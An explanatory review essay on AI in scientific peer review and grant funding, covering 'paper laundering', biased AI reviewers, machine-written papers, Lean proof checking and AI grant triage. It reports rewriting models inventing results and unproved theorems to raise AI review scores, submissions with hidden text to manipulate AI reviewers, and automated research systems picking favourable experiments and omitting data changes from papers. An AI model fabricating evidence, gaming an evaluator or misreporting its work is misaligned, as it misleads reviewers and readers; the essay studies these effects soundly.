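Baumann and colleagues then tested whether authors could raise these scores. They gave a model the full text of a paper and an AI review of it, and had the model rewrite the paper in a single step for about 25 cents. They call this "paper laundering". They tried 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on each of the 60 papers.

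The rewrite raised the AI score by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. GPT-5.4, the newer rewriting model, was more effective with all three reviewers. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores by more than Claude did. Baumann and colleagues see this as consistent with self-preference, though GPT models may simply favor similar academic writing. The judges in the résumé experiments also seemed to have similar preferences.

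A gain of 0.45 is about as large as the noise in a single AI review. In *Style over Substance*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review the same papers repeatedly, and four models' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5. An author could gain as much by chance as from a rewrite. But chance lowers scores as often as it raises them, while a rewrite raises them on average, which would matter most for papers near the cutoff.

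Baumann and colleagues examined what the rewriting had changed in five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic. The additions that looked substantive were mostly made up, including a section of invented experimental results and a theorem without a proof. The average gain therefore reflects both better presentation and fabrication, and the experiment can't separate their effects. This matters because inventing results is misconduct, unlike polishing a paper, which is normal practice.

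To isolate the effect of wording, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half of them accepted, with instructions to keep the claims and evidence the same. All six AI reviewers preferred the confident version more often than the cautious one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the confident version scored higher for 40% of papers and the cautious one for 6%. Sonnet would have accepted 21% of papers only in their confident version and 3% only in their cautious one, compared with 6% and 1% for GPT-5.5.

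The cautious versions were unusually hesitant, with about nine times as many hedging words as the originals. All six reviewers scored them lower than the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher. Authors who already write with ordinary confidence therefore have little to gain from sounding more confident. The more serious danger is that an AI reviewer would penalise researchers for being open about their doubts.

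The researchers also wrote versions with features typical of native or non-native English, and these received almost the same scores. That is good news for people who write in a second language. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that human reviewers give the same abstract lower ratings when its English seems non-native.

Laundering also made the papers more alike. The average similarity between papers, measured on their abstracts and introductions, rose from 0.497 to 0.529, a large change relative to the usual variation between pairs. All the rewriting was done with models from one company, so papers might converge less if authors used a wider range of tools.

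### Ten rounds of review and revision

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran a larger experiment in which a model reviewed and revised each paper ten times. Their 984 papers came from ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system that several language-processing conferences share, and about a third had been unsuccessful submissions. Reviewers there score papers from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

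The researchers varied how much the model could change each paper. In the constrained setting, it could make only superficial edits. The default setting neither prohibited nor encouraged deeper changes. In the adversarial setting, the model could do whatever it thought would get the paper accepted, including inventing evidence. For comparison, the researchers also had the model score each unedited paper again. The table gives the share of papers whose score had changed at the end.

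| Setting | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited paper, scored again | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Constrained | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Default | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Adversarial | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Constrained editing raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% rose without any editing. The editing still had an effect, because the share of edited papers that rose was 14 percentage points larger than the share that fell, whereas the two shares were almost equal among unedited papers. The average gain was 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by the usual standards.

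Rejected papers gained more from constrained editing than accepted ones. Scores rose for 42% of rejected papers and fell for 19%, compared with 33% and 24% of accepted papers. Widespread editing of this kind would therefore narrow the score gap between weak and strong submissions, an effect called quality compression.

The adversarial setting, which allowed the model to cheat, raised as many scores as the constrained setting but lowered more. The model seldom used the most blatant kinds of fabrication, perhaps because of its safety training. Hatzel and colleagues also suggest that new material may have contradicted the rest of the paper, and that the reviewing model penalised these contradictions.

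Hatzel and colleagues based the default setting on Baumann and colleagues' instructions, but removed the parts that could lead to substantive changes. The effect was very small and was not significant at their strict threshold of 0.001 (p = 0.012). The larger gains in the 60-paper experiment may therefore have depended on invented content, or GPT-5.4 may be a better editor than Qwen3.6-35B, the smaller open-weight model that Hatzel and colleagues used. The experiments also used different conferences and scoring scales, so comparing them can't settle which explanation is right.

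The same Qwen model reviewed and edited the papers, with the same review instructions throughout. An author in this position would know exactly which model a conference uses and how the conference has instructed it. Most authors would know less, and Hatzel and colleagues did not test whether the gains would carry over to another reviewer. Even with this advantage, the gains were modest. But GPT models in the 60-paper experiment also raised Claude's scores, so the editor and the reviewer don't have to be the same model.

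### Why agreement on untouched papers is not enough

Conferences often judge an AI reviewer by how well its scores match human scores. By that standard, some of the models that Hatzel and colleagues tested look acceptable. Qwen's scores had an average correlation of 0.28 with human scores, compared with 0.26 between human reviewers. This comparison favors the model because the researchers matched each AI score with the closest human score for that paper. Measured by average error, the best AI reviewer did only slightly better than giving every paper a 2.5. Its scores were off by 0.65 points, compared with 0.68 for the constant score.

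But even much better agreement would not show that a reviewer is hard to game. Two AI reviewers could be equally good on papers that have not been rewritten, with scores that both have a correlation of 0.5 with scientific quality. One might score only presentation, which goes along with quality because careful researchers tend to write carefully. The other might measure quality directly but with a lot of random error.

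Now suppose half the authors, chosen at random, use a model that improves presentation by two standard deviations without changing the science. The scores from the reviewer that measures quality stay the same, but the scores from the reviewer that looks at presentation now depend partly on who used the model, so their correlation with quality falls from 0.5 to 0.35. If all authors used the model and gained equally, the presentation scores would all rise but the ranking would stay the same. If the model brought every paper up to the same standard of presentation, the correlation would fall to zero. This is how Goodhart's law would apply to peer review, and it could not be predicted from the original correlation.

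*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared a simple classifier, which predicts acceptance from a paper's words and layout, with two small language models trained for the same purpose. The classifier and one of the language models ranked 1,667 original ICLR papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73. Yang and Wang then had a model write alternative versions of single paragraphs and kept those that passed automated checks for unchanged facts and claims. Within each of 198 papers, they ranked these alternatives by how much each one raised the classifier's score and, separately, the language model's score. The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.01, so on average the classifier would not have helped an author pick the draft that the language model scored higher.

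The effects in this experiment were tiny. Even when a language model picked its favourite from five alternatives, the score rose by less than 2 points out of 100 compared with a random choice. The lack of agreement may partly mean that these models hardly respond to the wording of a single paragraph. They also produce only a number, whereas the AI reviewers in the other experiments write full reviews. Still, the result gives conferences reason not to assume that an evaluator that ranks papers well also rewards the right changes to a paper. Authors who tune a draft to one AI reviewer may also gain nothing from another.

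### Telling improvement from gaming

A rewritten paper may deserve its higher score, because clarity makes a paper better and reviewers are supposed to care about it. Baumann and colleagues consider this objection and reply that laundering is fully automatic, adds no experiments and targets the AI reviewer's preferences, and that authors who don't check the result risk plagiarism or misconduct. They add that papers would grow more alike even if the text became clearer. These are good reasons to worry about the practice, but they don't show whether readers would find the rewritten papers better or worse.

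Blind human judgment can show whether a higher AI score reflects a better paper. Qualified readers compare the original and the rewrite without knowing which is which and say which is better, and someone checks that the rewrite claims nothing the research didn't find. If the AI score rises but readers see no improvement, the rewrite has gamed the reviewer. If readers also prefer the rewrite, at least part of the gain is real.

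*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran most of this test, and readers preferred the rewritten papers. The system first looks for questions about a paper whose answers predict its citations in the following year. One model proposes a list of questions, another scores papers on each question, and a statistical model uses the scores to predict citations. The system then adjusts the list and tries again. The final list had more than 60 questions and predicted citations better than human reviewers' ratings did.

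In the second stage, a model repeatedly edits a paper's text, but not its tables of results, to raise its score on these questions. Borderline papers' AI scores rose by 3.3 points on a 10-point scale with OpenAI's o3, and clearly accepted papers' scores rose by 1.7.

The researchers then showed 364 pairs of original and revised papers to people who had or were working towards a relevant doctorate. Three people judged each pair. A majority preferred the revised version in 287 cases, or 79%. All three preferred the revised version in 174 cases and the original in 12. The revised versions received about 74% of individual votes.

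This is good evidence that optimising for an AI score can produce papers that expert readers prefer, but it doesn't show that all of the optimisation helped. When Zhao and colleagues removed the special list of questions and just asked for a paper with more impact, borderline papers gained 1.2 points instead of 3.3. The readers compared only the fully optimised papers with the originals. They might have liked the simpler edit just as much, in which case the other two points could come from gaming the AI reviewer.

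Zhao and colleagues also concede that the revisions may have changed the scientific content. A reader who prefers the smoother version may not notice a small error in how it describes a method.

Revision can also improve the research itself. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs new experiments as well as editing the text. It revised 30 ICLR papers, most of them previously rejected, over five rounds. An AI reviewer guided most of the revisions and scored every version without seeing earlier ones. The average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each paper.

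As a check, the researchers used Stanford Reviewer, a separate AI tool whose feedback the system never saw. Its scores rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a little over half as much. Some of that gain may be luck, because the comparison uses the best of up to five revisions. If the tool's scores vary by half a point from one run to the next, picking the best of five equally good versions would add almost 0.6 points. But Vats and colleagues report that the tool's scores tended to rise from round to round, which picking the best version can't explain.

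The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 in the idea itself. This pattern is plausible for real improvement, since more experiments can strengthen the evidence for an idea but can't make it original. A full revision cost about $65, roughly 260 times as much as laundering a paper.

| Study | Change in AI score | Did people compare both versions blind? |
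|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | +0.45 out of 10 | No, but the researchers read five rewritten papers |
| Hatzel and colleagues | 36% of papers rose and 22% fell (constrained setting) | No |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Confident versions beat the originals with two of six reviewers | No |
| Yang and Wang | Less than 2 points out of 100 | No, but one author checked a sample for unchanged content |
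| Vats and colleagues | +1.16 from the guiding reviewer, +0.65 from a separate one | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | +3.3 out of 10 for borderline papers | Yes, and a majority preferred 79% of the revised papers |

*LLM-REVal* (2025) describes another blind human check, but that check compared different papers, some written by people and some by models, instead of two versions of the same paper.

The two experiments most often cited as evidence of gaming have no human comparison. Hatzel and colleagues call such a comparison the best test but say it is virtually impossible to have reviewers assess edited submissions afterwards. A full second round of peer review would be hard to organise, but Zhao and colleagues collected more than a thousand blind judgments. The most informative next step would be to run the same blind comparison on laundered papers and pay some of the readers to check the claims.

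### What to test before automating

Baumann and colleagues also consider the objection that AI reviewers' present flaws don't matter because the reviewers will improve. They reply that possible future progress can't justify using a system that fails today, and they worry that the best models may not be equally available to everyone. Some of what AI reviewers write is already good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged that GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the best human one for 49% of papers, although AI reviewers also made some incorrect criticisms. But a reviewer that writes useful comments can still give a paper a higher score when only its wording has changed, and the models that rewrite papers are improving too.

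The last objection is that conferences can't stop reviewers from using AI anyway. Baumann and colleagues answer that they don't want a ban. They accept AI help for human reviewers and for tasks whose results people can easily check, such as finding invented references. They oppose letting models make judgments that affect acceptance before anyone has tested them properly.

They give two experiments as examples of proper testing. NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigned participating reviewers to work without AI, with a model they could use freely, or with more structured AI help. Area chairs then assessed the reviews without knowing which group they came from. EMNLP 2026, a language-processing conference, showed authors AI reviews only after they had replied to their human reviewers, so the AI could not affect decisions. These experiments can show whether AI reviews are useful, but they don't test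 whether authors can game those reviews.

Baumann and colleagues want conferences to test an AI reviewer on rewritten papers before relying on it, and to publish its instructions and model version so that outsiders can look for bias. But publishing these details would give every author the knowledge that Hatzel and colleagues gave their editing model. A conference could reduce this risk by waiting until after the submission deadline to publish them, though authors could still use them the following year if the reviewer stayed the same.

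## Machine-written papers before machine reviewers

When a model produces a whole paper, rather than polishing one based on research people have done, the reviewer also has to work out whether anyone did the research at all. *LLM-REVal*, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, simulates a conference as a closed loop in which models write, review and revise papers, although no real decision depended on it.

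### A simulated conference

Li and colleagues started with 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics. For each one, a "research agent" built on two DeepSeek models wrote a new paper from the original's keywords. It searched the literature, ranked possible ideas, planned experiments and drafted the text, removing references it couldn't verify.

The agent predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, then wrote them up as if it had obtained them. To stop it from winning by inventing spectacular results, the researchers capped each claimed improvement over earlier methods at the improvement reported in the matching human paper. But invented results can still be tidier than real ones, which may include a dataset where the method fails.

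A "review agent" then scored both sets of papers from 1 to 10. It used one model to simulate three reviewers, the authors' replies, the reviewers' reconsideration and an area chair's metareview. It accepted papers with an average score of at least 6. The others were revised and reviewed again, for up to six rounds in all.

The researchers tested the reviewer on 100 human-written ICLR submissions, half of them accepted. GPT-5.5, the main reviewing model, predicted 80% of the decisions correctly, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.53. But the rejected papers had human scores of 1 to 4 and the accepted ones 6 to 9. That leaves out many borderline papers, which are the hardest to judge, so both figures would probably be lower for a normal mix of submissions. The test also couldn't measure how well the reviewer judges machine-written papers.

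### Higher scores for machine-written papers

| Reviewing model | Average score, human papers | Average score, machine papers | Human papers accepted | Machine papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

All three models gave the machine-written papers higher scores on average. The differences are small, but they matter when many papers score close to the cutoff. Gemini's average scores differed by 0.14 points, and its acceptance rates differed by 24 percentage points.

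Self-preference in the narrow sense can't explain the gap, because DeepSeek models wrote the papers and GPT-5.5 showed the largest difference in scores. A shared preference for AI prose may explain part of it. When a model polished 40% of the text in human papers, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

To check whether people also preferred the machine-written papers, Li and colleagues showed 15 pairs of papers to thirteen people with graduate-level training in computer science, without telling them which papers were machine-written. Two people judged each pair. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the machine paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

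That is 17 judgments against 10. If the annotators had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about a quarter of the time. A bigger problem is that the researchers picked the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer had most favoured the machine paper, by about 0.8 points on average. Even an unbiased reviewer makes random errors, and people will tend to disagree with it where those errors are largest. They might have disagreed in the opposite direction on the 15 pairs in which it most favoured the human paper. A random sample of pairs would have been a fairer test.

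A third of the human judgments went to papers describing experiments that never took place, which also shows how little a text can reveal about the work behind it.

### Revision and papers about risks

After the first revision, GPT-5.5's scores rose by an average of 0.30 points for human papers and 0.43 for machine papers. But the researchers revised only papers with low scores, and a low score is partly bad luck, so some would have risen on a second reading anyway. Hatzel and colleagues measured this effect by rescoring unedited papers, but this comparison has no such control.

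A second human check suggests that chance played a large part. In 22 pairs of original and revised papers, the researchers found 230 criticisms that had disappeared from the reviews after revision. Of these, 56 called for things that editing the text couldn't provide, such as new comparisons. Annotators found that the revisions had addressed 81 of the other 174. About two thirds of the 230 criticisms had disappeared even though the model writing the papers hadn't resolved them.

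Some human-written papers failed all six rounds, and most of these were about risks or limitations, such as bias, model failures or attacks on models. GPT-5.5's average score for this group fell from 5.00 to 4.75 over five revisions. Human reviewers had given these papers average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several.

The researchers then matched papers about limitations with papers that proposed new methods and had the same human scores. The three AI reviewers scored the papers about limitations 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. This is a better test, but some gap would appear automatically if the researchers drew the papers about limitations from the ones that kept failing. The researchers speculate that models learn in training to favour positive responses. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also found that AI reviewers penalise cautious wording. If the pattern holds more widely,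 AI reviewers could make it harder to publish research on what is wrong with AI.

### A real conference with AI authors and reviewers

Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI tried a similar arrangement at Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025. Each paper had to have an AI as its main author and disclose how much AI had contributed at each stage. People could be co-authors, and people made the final decisions.

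Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored the other 253 from 1 to 6, and the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers after considering both kinds of review.

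| AI reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the human expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three models used the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned to match human scores on past ICLR papers, but Gemini's average was almost two points higher than GPT-5's. Gemini couldn't score a paper above 6, so if it scored papers higher than the experts did, the experts' average was at most about 3.3, well below the 4 a paper needed to qualify for expert review. Some drop is natural when a conference picks papers for their high AI scores. The experts read none of the 174 papers that fell short, so the results don't show how many good papers the AI reviewers turned away.

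The AI reviewers were useful for finding contradictions within a paper, such as a statistic given as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. They were less reliable at judging the research behind the paper. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that the authors had not finished the experiments or had reported only the favourable results.

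An economics professor praised a paper on simulated job markets as interesting and well supported. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who also reviewed for the conference, told Science News that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important" (*A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*).

An automated check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in 142 of the 253 complete submissions. Two papers contained text meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither. Papers that reported almost entirely AI work at every stage made up 23% of submissions but only 15% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that human involvement improved the work, but the difference amounts to about four accepted papers and could easily be chance.

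The organisers concluded that AI reviewers can catch some technical problems and may help authors before submission or assist human reviewers. They also warned of flattering reviews, invented references and a lack of creativity in the research.

### What a paper leaves out

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng et al., 2025) found that AI reviewers often accepted fabricated papers, sometimes after raising concerns about them. A more careful reader would catch some of these, but other flaws can't be detected from the text. If a researcher tries 20 useless methods, each with a 5% chance of looking like a real improvement, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A paper that describes only that method can have exactly the same text as an honest paper by someone who tried a single method.

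Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found this kind of selection in two systems that carry out research and write papers automatically. In one test, they gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate experiments and arranged the scores so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system chose that experiment in 49% of trials, but it never chose the weakest one when the test scores agreed with the other results. Both systems also sometimes used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, without always reporting this in the paper.

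The researchers then asked a model to detect four kinds of flaw, using 200 projects for each, half of them flawed. From the paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, about chance. With the code and the logs of every run, it was right 74% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had planted some of the flaws by editing the code and logs, which favours a judge that can see those files. But if a paper leaves out the evidence of a flaw, even a stronger model reading only the paper would have to guess.

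Luo and colleagues want conferences to require code and complete logs for machine-run research. Such research could be easier to check than human research in this respect, because software can record every attempt automatically. Submitters would still have to provide the whole record.

### Running the code

Some AI reviewers already read more than the paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, several scientists were impressed that AI reviewers had read the authors' code and found errors there. One scientist thought a human reviewer would not have opened the code. Another hadn't checked such a criticism by hand but had asked a different AI model, Claude, which said it was correct.

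*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks a paper's claims against the literature, the derivations and the code, and runs the code when it can. The researchers tested it on 300 papers, including 52 from Agents4Science. Of the claims that human annotators could settle, 56% in the Agents4Science papers were flawed or questionable, compared with 30% in accepted ICLR papers and 46% in rejected ones. These rates are probably higher than usual because the researchers favoured papers and claims that had drawn criticism.

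FactReview wrongly marked 8.4% of the flawed or questionable claims in the Agents4Science papers as supported. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did so for 18.9%, although it had the same instructions and could also run code.

Running code can expose problems that are not apparent from a paper's text. One paper described software that generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. FactReview ran it on the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", and found that in both cases the software passed the same description to the part that draws the scene. A model that had assessed the paper in a single pass had accepted the claim that the instructions controlled the result.

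But such checks are often impossible. Only 28 of the 300 papers had code. FactReview completed at least one experiment for 14 of them and got usable evidence for 8. For the 28 papers with code, running it lowered the share of bad claims that FactReview accepted from 8.0% to 6.5%. Across all 300 papers, checking the literature had a larger effect on how many problems FactReview found.

A tool also helps only if the reviewer uses it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 357 errors that models had planted in recent papers. In the astrophysics papers, a system that had to fetch and read the cited works caught 47% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code, one of the other systems, could also fetch the cited works but never did. Requiring this step gave no advantage in the machine-learning papers, perhaps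 because the models had already learned that literature. The test left out novelty and significance, which have no agreed right answers, so it didn't measure the weakness Wechsler saw.

In *Review the Code, Not the Story*, Chen (2026) proposes making code the main submission. Authors would submit it with a short list of claims, and the conference's AI would run the code and write the account that reviewers read. Authors couldn't edit that account, which would leave them less room to win reviewers over with good prose. The proposal is untested. Running the final code can show whether it produces the reported numbers, but not how many other versions the authors tried first.

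### Checking proofs by machine

Machine checking goes furthest in mathematics. With a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel isn't a language model, and elegant writing can't affect the result.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Within a day, other people had rerun the check, and two organisations that support Lean and its library had certified the proof without a journal's involvement (Fukui, 2026, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*). A model helped write this proof, and the machine check of it was reliable.

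It helped that the theorem was already in Lean's public library, so everyone could agree on what the proof had to establish. For a new result, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, because a model that can't fake a proof can still pass Lean's check by changing the claim. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had models translate 20 mathematics papers into Lean. All 20 passed Lean's check, but experts found that 21 of the 494 formal statements didn't match the papers. In one example, the system had assumed key facts that it was supposed to prove.

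This problem also affects well-known results. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's public mathematics repository have Lean versions. It also cites a preprint arguing that parts of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof don't match their formal versions. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) points out that even a proof that passes a formal check can offer little insight into the wider field.

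Formal checking could particularly help authors whom reviewers have little reason to trust. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a claimed solution to a well-known problem about magic squares to a number theory journal. The reviewer declined to look for an error, because proofs of this problem almost always contain one that is hard to find, and suggested using Lean. Fukui did this with AI coding agents and found that the manuscript had skipped a step its methods couldn't establish. The reviewer's suspicion was correct, but a reviewer who reasoned the same way would also have turned away a correct proof, which Lean would have accepted regardless of who wrote it.

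## Grant applications, from more proposals to automated triage

A grant proposal describes research that nobody has done yet, so a funder has no proof to check and no results to reproduce. Most funders ask several experts to read each proposal and score it. A panel then ranks the proposals and funds them from the top until the money runs out. AI has made proposals much quicker to write, and a few funders now use it to help decide which ones get a full expert review.

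### Why applications have increased

Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), collected application figures from 12 funders in six countries. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, which means they grew by about 34% in 2025 alone. The increases ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

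Rees and Wilsdon think AI played a significant part, because the growth began soon after ChatGPT's release, but they accept there could be other explanations. Their survey has no comparison group of applicants without AI. Applicants to both fellowships could use ChatGPT, so something else probably explains much of the gap between 14% and 142%. Most of the growth also came more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Slow adoption and better models could explain the delay, but so could other changes in 2025.

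According to Salmon (2026) in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, competition for British grants also reflects tighter finances, with fewer opportunities in some areas and more pressure on researchers to win certain grants. A falling success rate can increase the number of applications even without AI. A scientist who keeps applying until one proposal succeeds will send five on average if the success rate is 20%, and ten if it is 10%. The extra applications then push the success rate down further. AI and a shortage of money can therefore make each other's effects worse, and total application numbers don't show how much each contributes.

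Rees expects the number of proposals to grow faster because of AI agents, which can carry out a long task with little supervision. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees describes agents that learn from a researcher's publications, the funder's criteria and past winning proposals, then write and submit an application. Wilsdon says growth is already faster in early figures for 2026.

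### Quality compression

Rees argues that quality compression makes the best applications harder to pick out, because "the quality floor rises, but the ceiling stays the same". That would make the growing number of applications a bigger problem.

Suppose an excellent proposal deserves 90 points out of 100 and a good one deserves 80, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The excellent proposal will get the higher score 92% of the time. If AI halves each proposal's distance from 100, so that they deserve 95 and 90, the excellent proposal will get the higher score only 76% of the time, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

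As with job applications, this is a loss if AI hides differences in substance, but not if it only evens out differences in polish. In a grant proposal, a model can supply a plausible method, a list of risks and a plan for managing them. Reviewers have treated these as signs that a scientist has thought the project through, but they may now show only that the scientist used a good model.

The clearest evidence of compression comes from the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, the scheme whose applications rose by 142%. In *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, the political scientist Munger describes a preprint by Martin Bulla and Peter Mikula on the fellowships' scores. The share of proposals above a given score hardly changed between 2018 and 2024, then jumped in 2025. A surge in applicants would normally include many weak ones and lower that share, so the jump suggests that proposals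 did look better. It doesn't prove that AI was the cause, and overloaded reviewers may also have become more generous.

Munger adds that a grant application, unlike a research paper, contains no knowledge of its own. Improving a proposal that still gets rejected therefore helps hardly anyone, and the same is true of a cover letter.

### AI-assisted proposals at two American agencies

Unsuccessful proposals are usually confidential, so it is hard to tell whether AI helps applicants win. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, obtained every proposal that two large American universities had sent to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) for projects starting between 2021 and 2025. They also used the published abstracts of all grants the two agencies awarded for the same years. To the researchers' knowledge, people review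 both agencies' proposals, so the setting is one-sided, with AI used to write some proposals but not to judge them.

Qian and colleagues estimated AI involvement from the wording of the abstracts. They counted how often each word appeared in abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite the same abstracts to see which words a model would use more often. For example, if a word appears in 1% of the human sentences, 5% of the rewritten ones, and 1.4% of those in a later batch, a model probably wrote or changed about 10% of the sentences in that batch. The method combines the evidence from many words.

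The estimates rose sharply from 2023. Individual abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no AI text and another with AI text in roughly 10% to 15% of sentences. "High" AI use in this study is therefore fairly modest, though the method may miss text from newer models that don't write like GPT-3.5. Estimates for single abstracts are also imprecise because abstracts are short.

To measure how unusual a project was, the researchers converted each abstract into numbers, as Baumann and colleagues did with reviews. They calculated its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the abstracts from 0 to 100 by that distance. They then compared proposals by the same scientist with each other, which rules out the explanation that conventional scientists use more AI. The table shows how results differed between low AI use (the 25th percentile) and high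 AI use (the 75th).

| | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | about 5 points lower | about 4 points lower |
| Chance of winning a grant | no clear difference | about 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers published in the first year or two | no clear difference | about 5% more |

Distinctiveness also fell among the confidential submissions. The AI-assisted proposals seem to have contained more conventional ideas, not only more conventional prose. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 without changing the content, the abstracts' distinctiveness hardly changed. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, rewriting made conference papers more alike.

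The researchers stress that these are correlations, so AI may not have made the ideas more conventional. Scientists might write unusual proposals by hand and use a model for routine ones, since its training data includes many like them. This could also explain some of the higher success at NIH, if routine proposals have a better chance there.

In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian speculates that NIH reviewers may favour incremental projects that will reliably produce several papers, and that AI helps proposals fit this pattern. If so, human reviewers can push research towards familiar ideas without any AI judge. The additional papers suggest that NIH reviewers weren't simply fooled by good prose. But there was no clear increase in the most highly cited papers, and scientists who write a proposal with AI may also use it to write up their results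 faster. The study covers only one or two years of publications, too few to tell whether the more conventional projects will matter less in the long run.

### How la Caixa filters proposals

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, uses AI to pick out weak proposals for its biomedical programme, which offers three-year grants of up to €1 million. It trained its models on successful applications from previous years. According to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, three algorithms flagged 122 of the 714 applications in the 2025 round as unlikely to succeed. Two people then checked the flagged proposals and put 46 back into the competition. The foundation rejected the other 76, sent 638 to full review and funded 34.

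La Caixa rejects a proposal early only if both human reviewers agree with the AI that it is weak, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026). This human check makes the process much safer than automatic rejection, but it offers less protection if the AI and both reviewers make the same mistake, such as underrating an idea that looks unlike anything the foundation has funded before.

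The reviewers disagreed with the models about 46 of the 122 flagged proposals, or 38%. The models may still have been right about some of the 46, since a proposal can deserve a full review and have little chance of winning. Agreement on the other 76 doesn't show that the filter works well either. Because only about 5% of applicants won, almost any filter would look accurate. Rejecting 76 proposals at random would have lost the foundation fewer than four winners on average. A better test would be to send some of the rejected proposals through full review and see how they do.

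The filter also saves only a modest amount of work. Three experts review each proposal in full, so rejecting 76 proposals early avoids 228 of 2,142 detailed reviews, or 11%. But the two checkers each have to read 122 proposals, which adds 244 quick reviews. The foundation could save more work by flagging more proposals or dropping the human check, but either change would risk rejecting more good proposals.

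### What UKRI's triage does

CRANE, an academic cybersecurity network, used AI to triage applications for its own small grants. Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), supports CRANE through its engineering council, EPSRC, and has faced criticism over CRANE's triage. The University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?* lists press coverage that includes a Science report headlined "U.K. funder uses ‘AI triage’ to reject grant proposals".

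CRANE (2026) offered about £580,000 in total and up to £50,000 per project, enough for 11 projects at the maximum. Applicants could use AI to write their proposals, and CRANE warned them that it might use AI in its "initial assessment". It also promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a human panel would decide the final ranking.

In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals before anyone read them. Applicants could reasonably have expected an accountable reviewer to look at every proposal, although CRANE could argue that people still ranked the finalists, as its rules required. Any proposal written with AI and rejected at this stage was judged only by AI, with grant money at stake.

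Academics were dismayed. The University of Sheffield's list also includes a report that the funder defended its data security. On 5 October, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would review all applications again. If CRANE publishes how the rejected half fares with human readers, the new review could show how many good proposals the AI had rejected.

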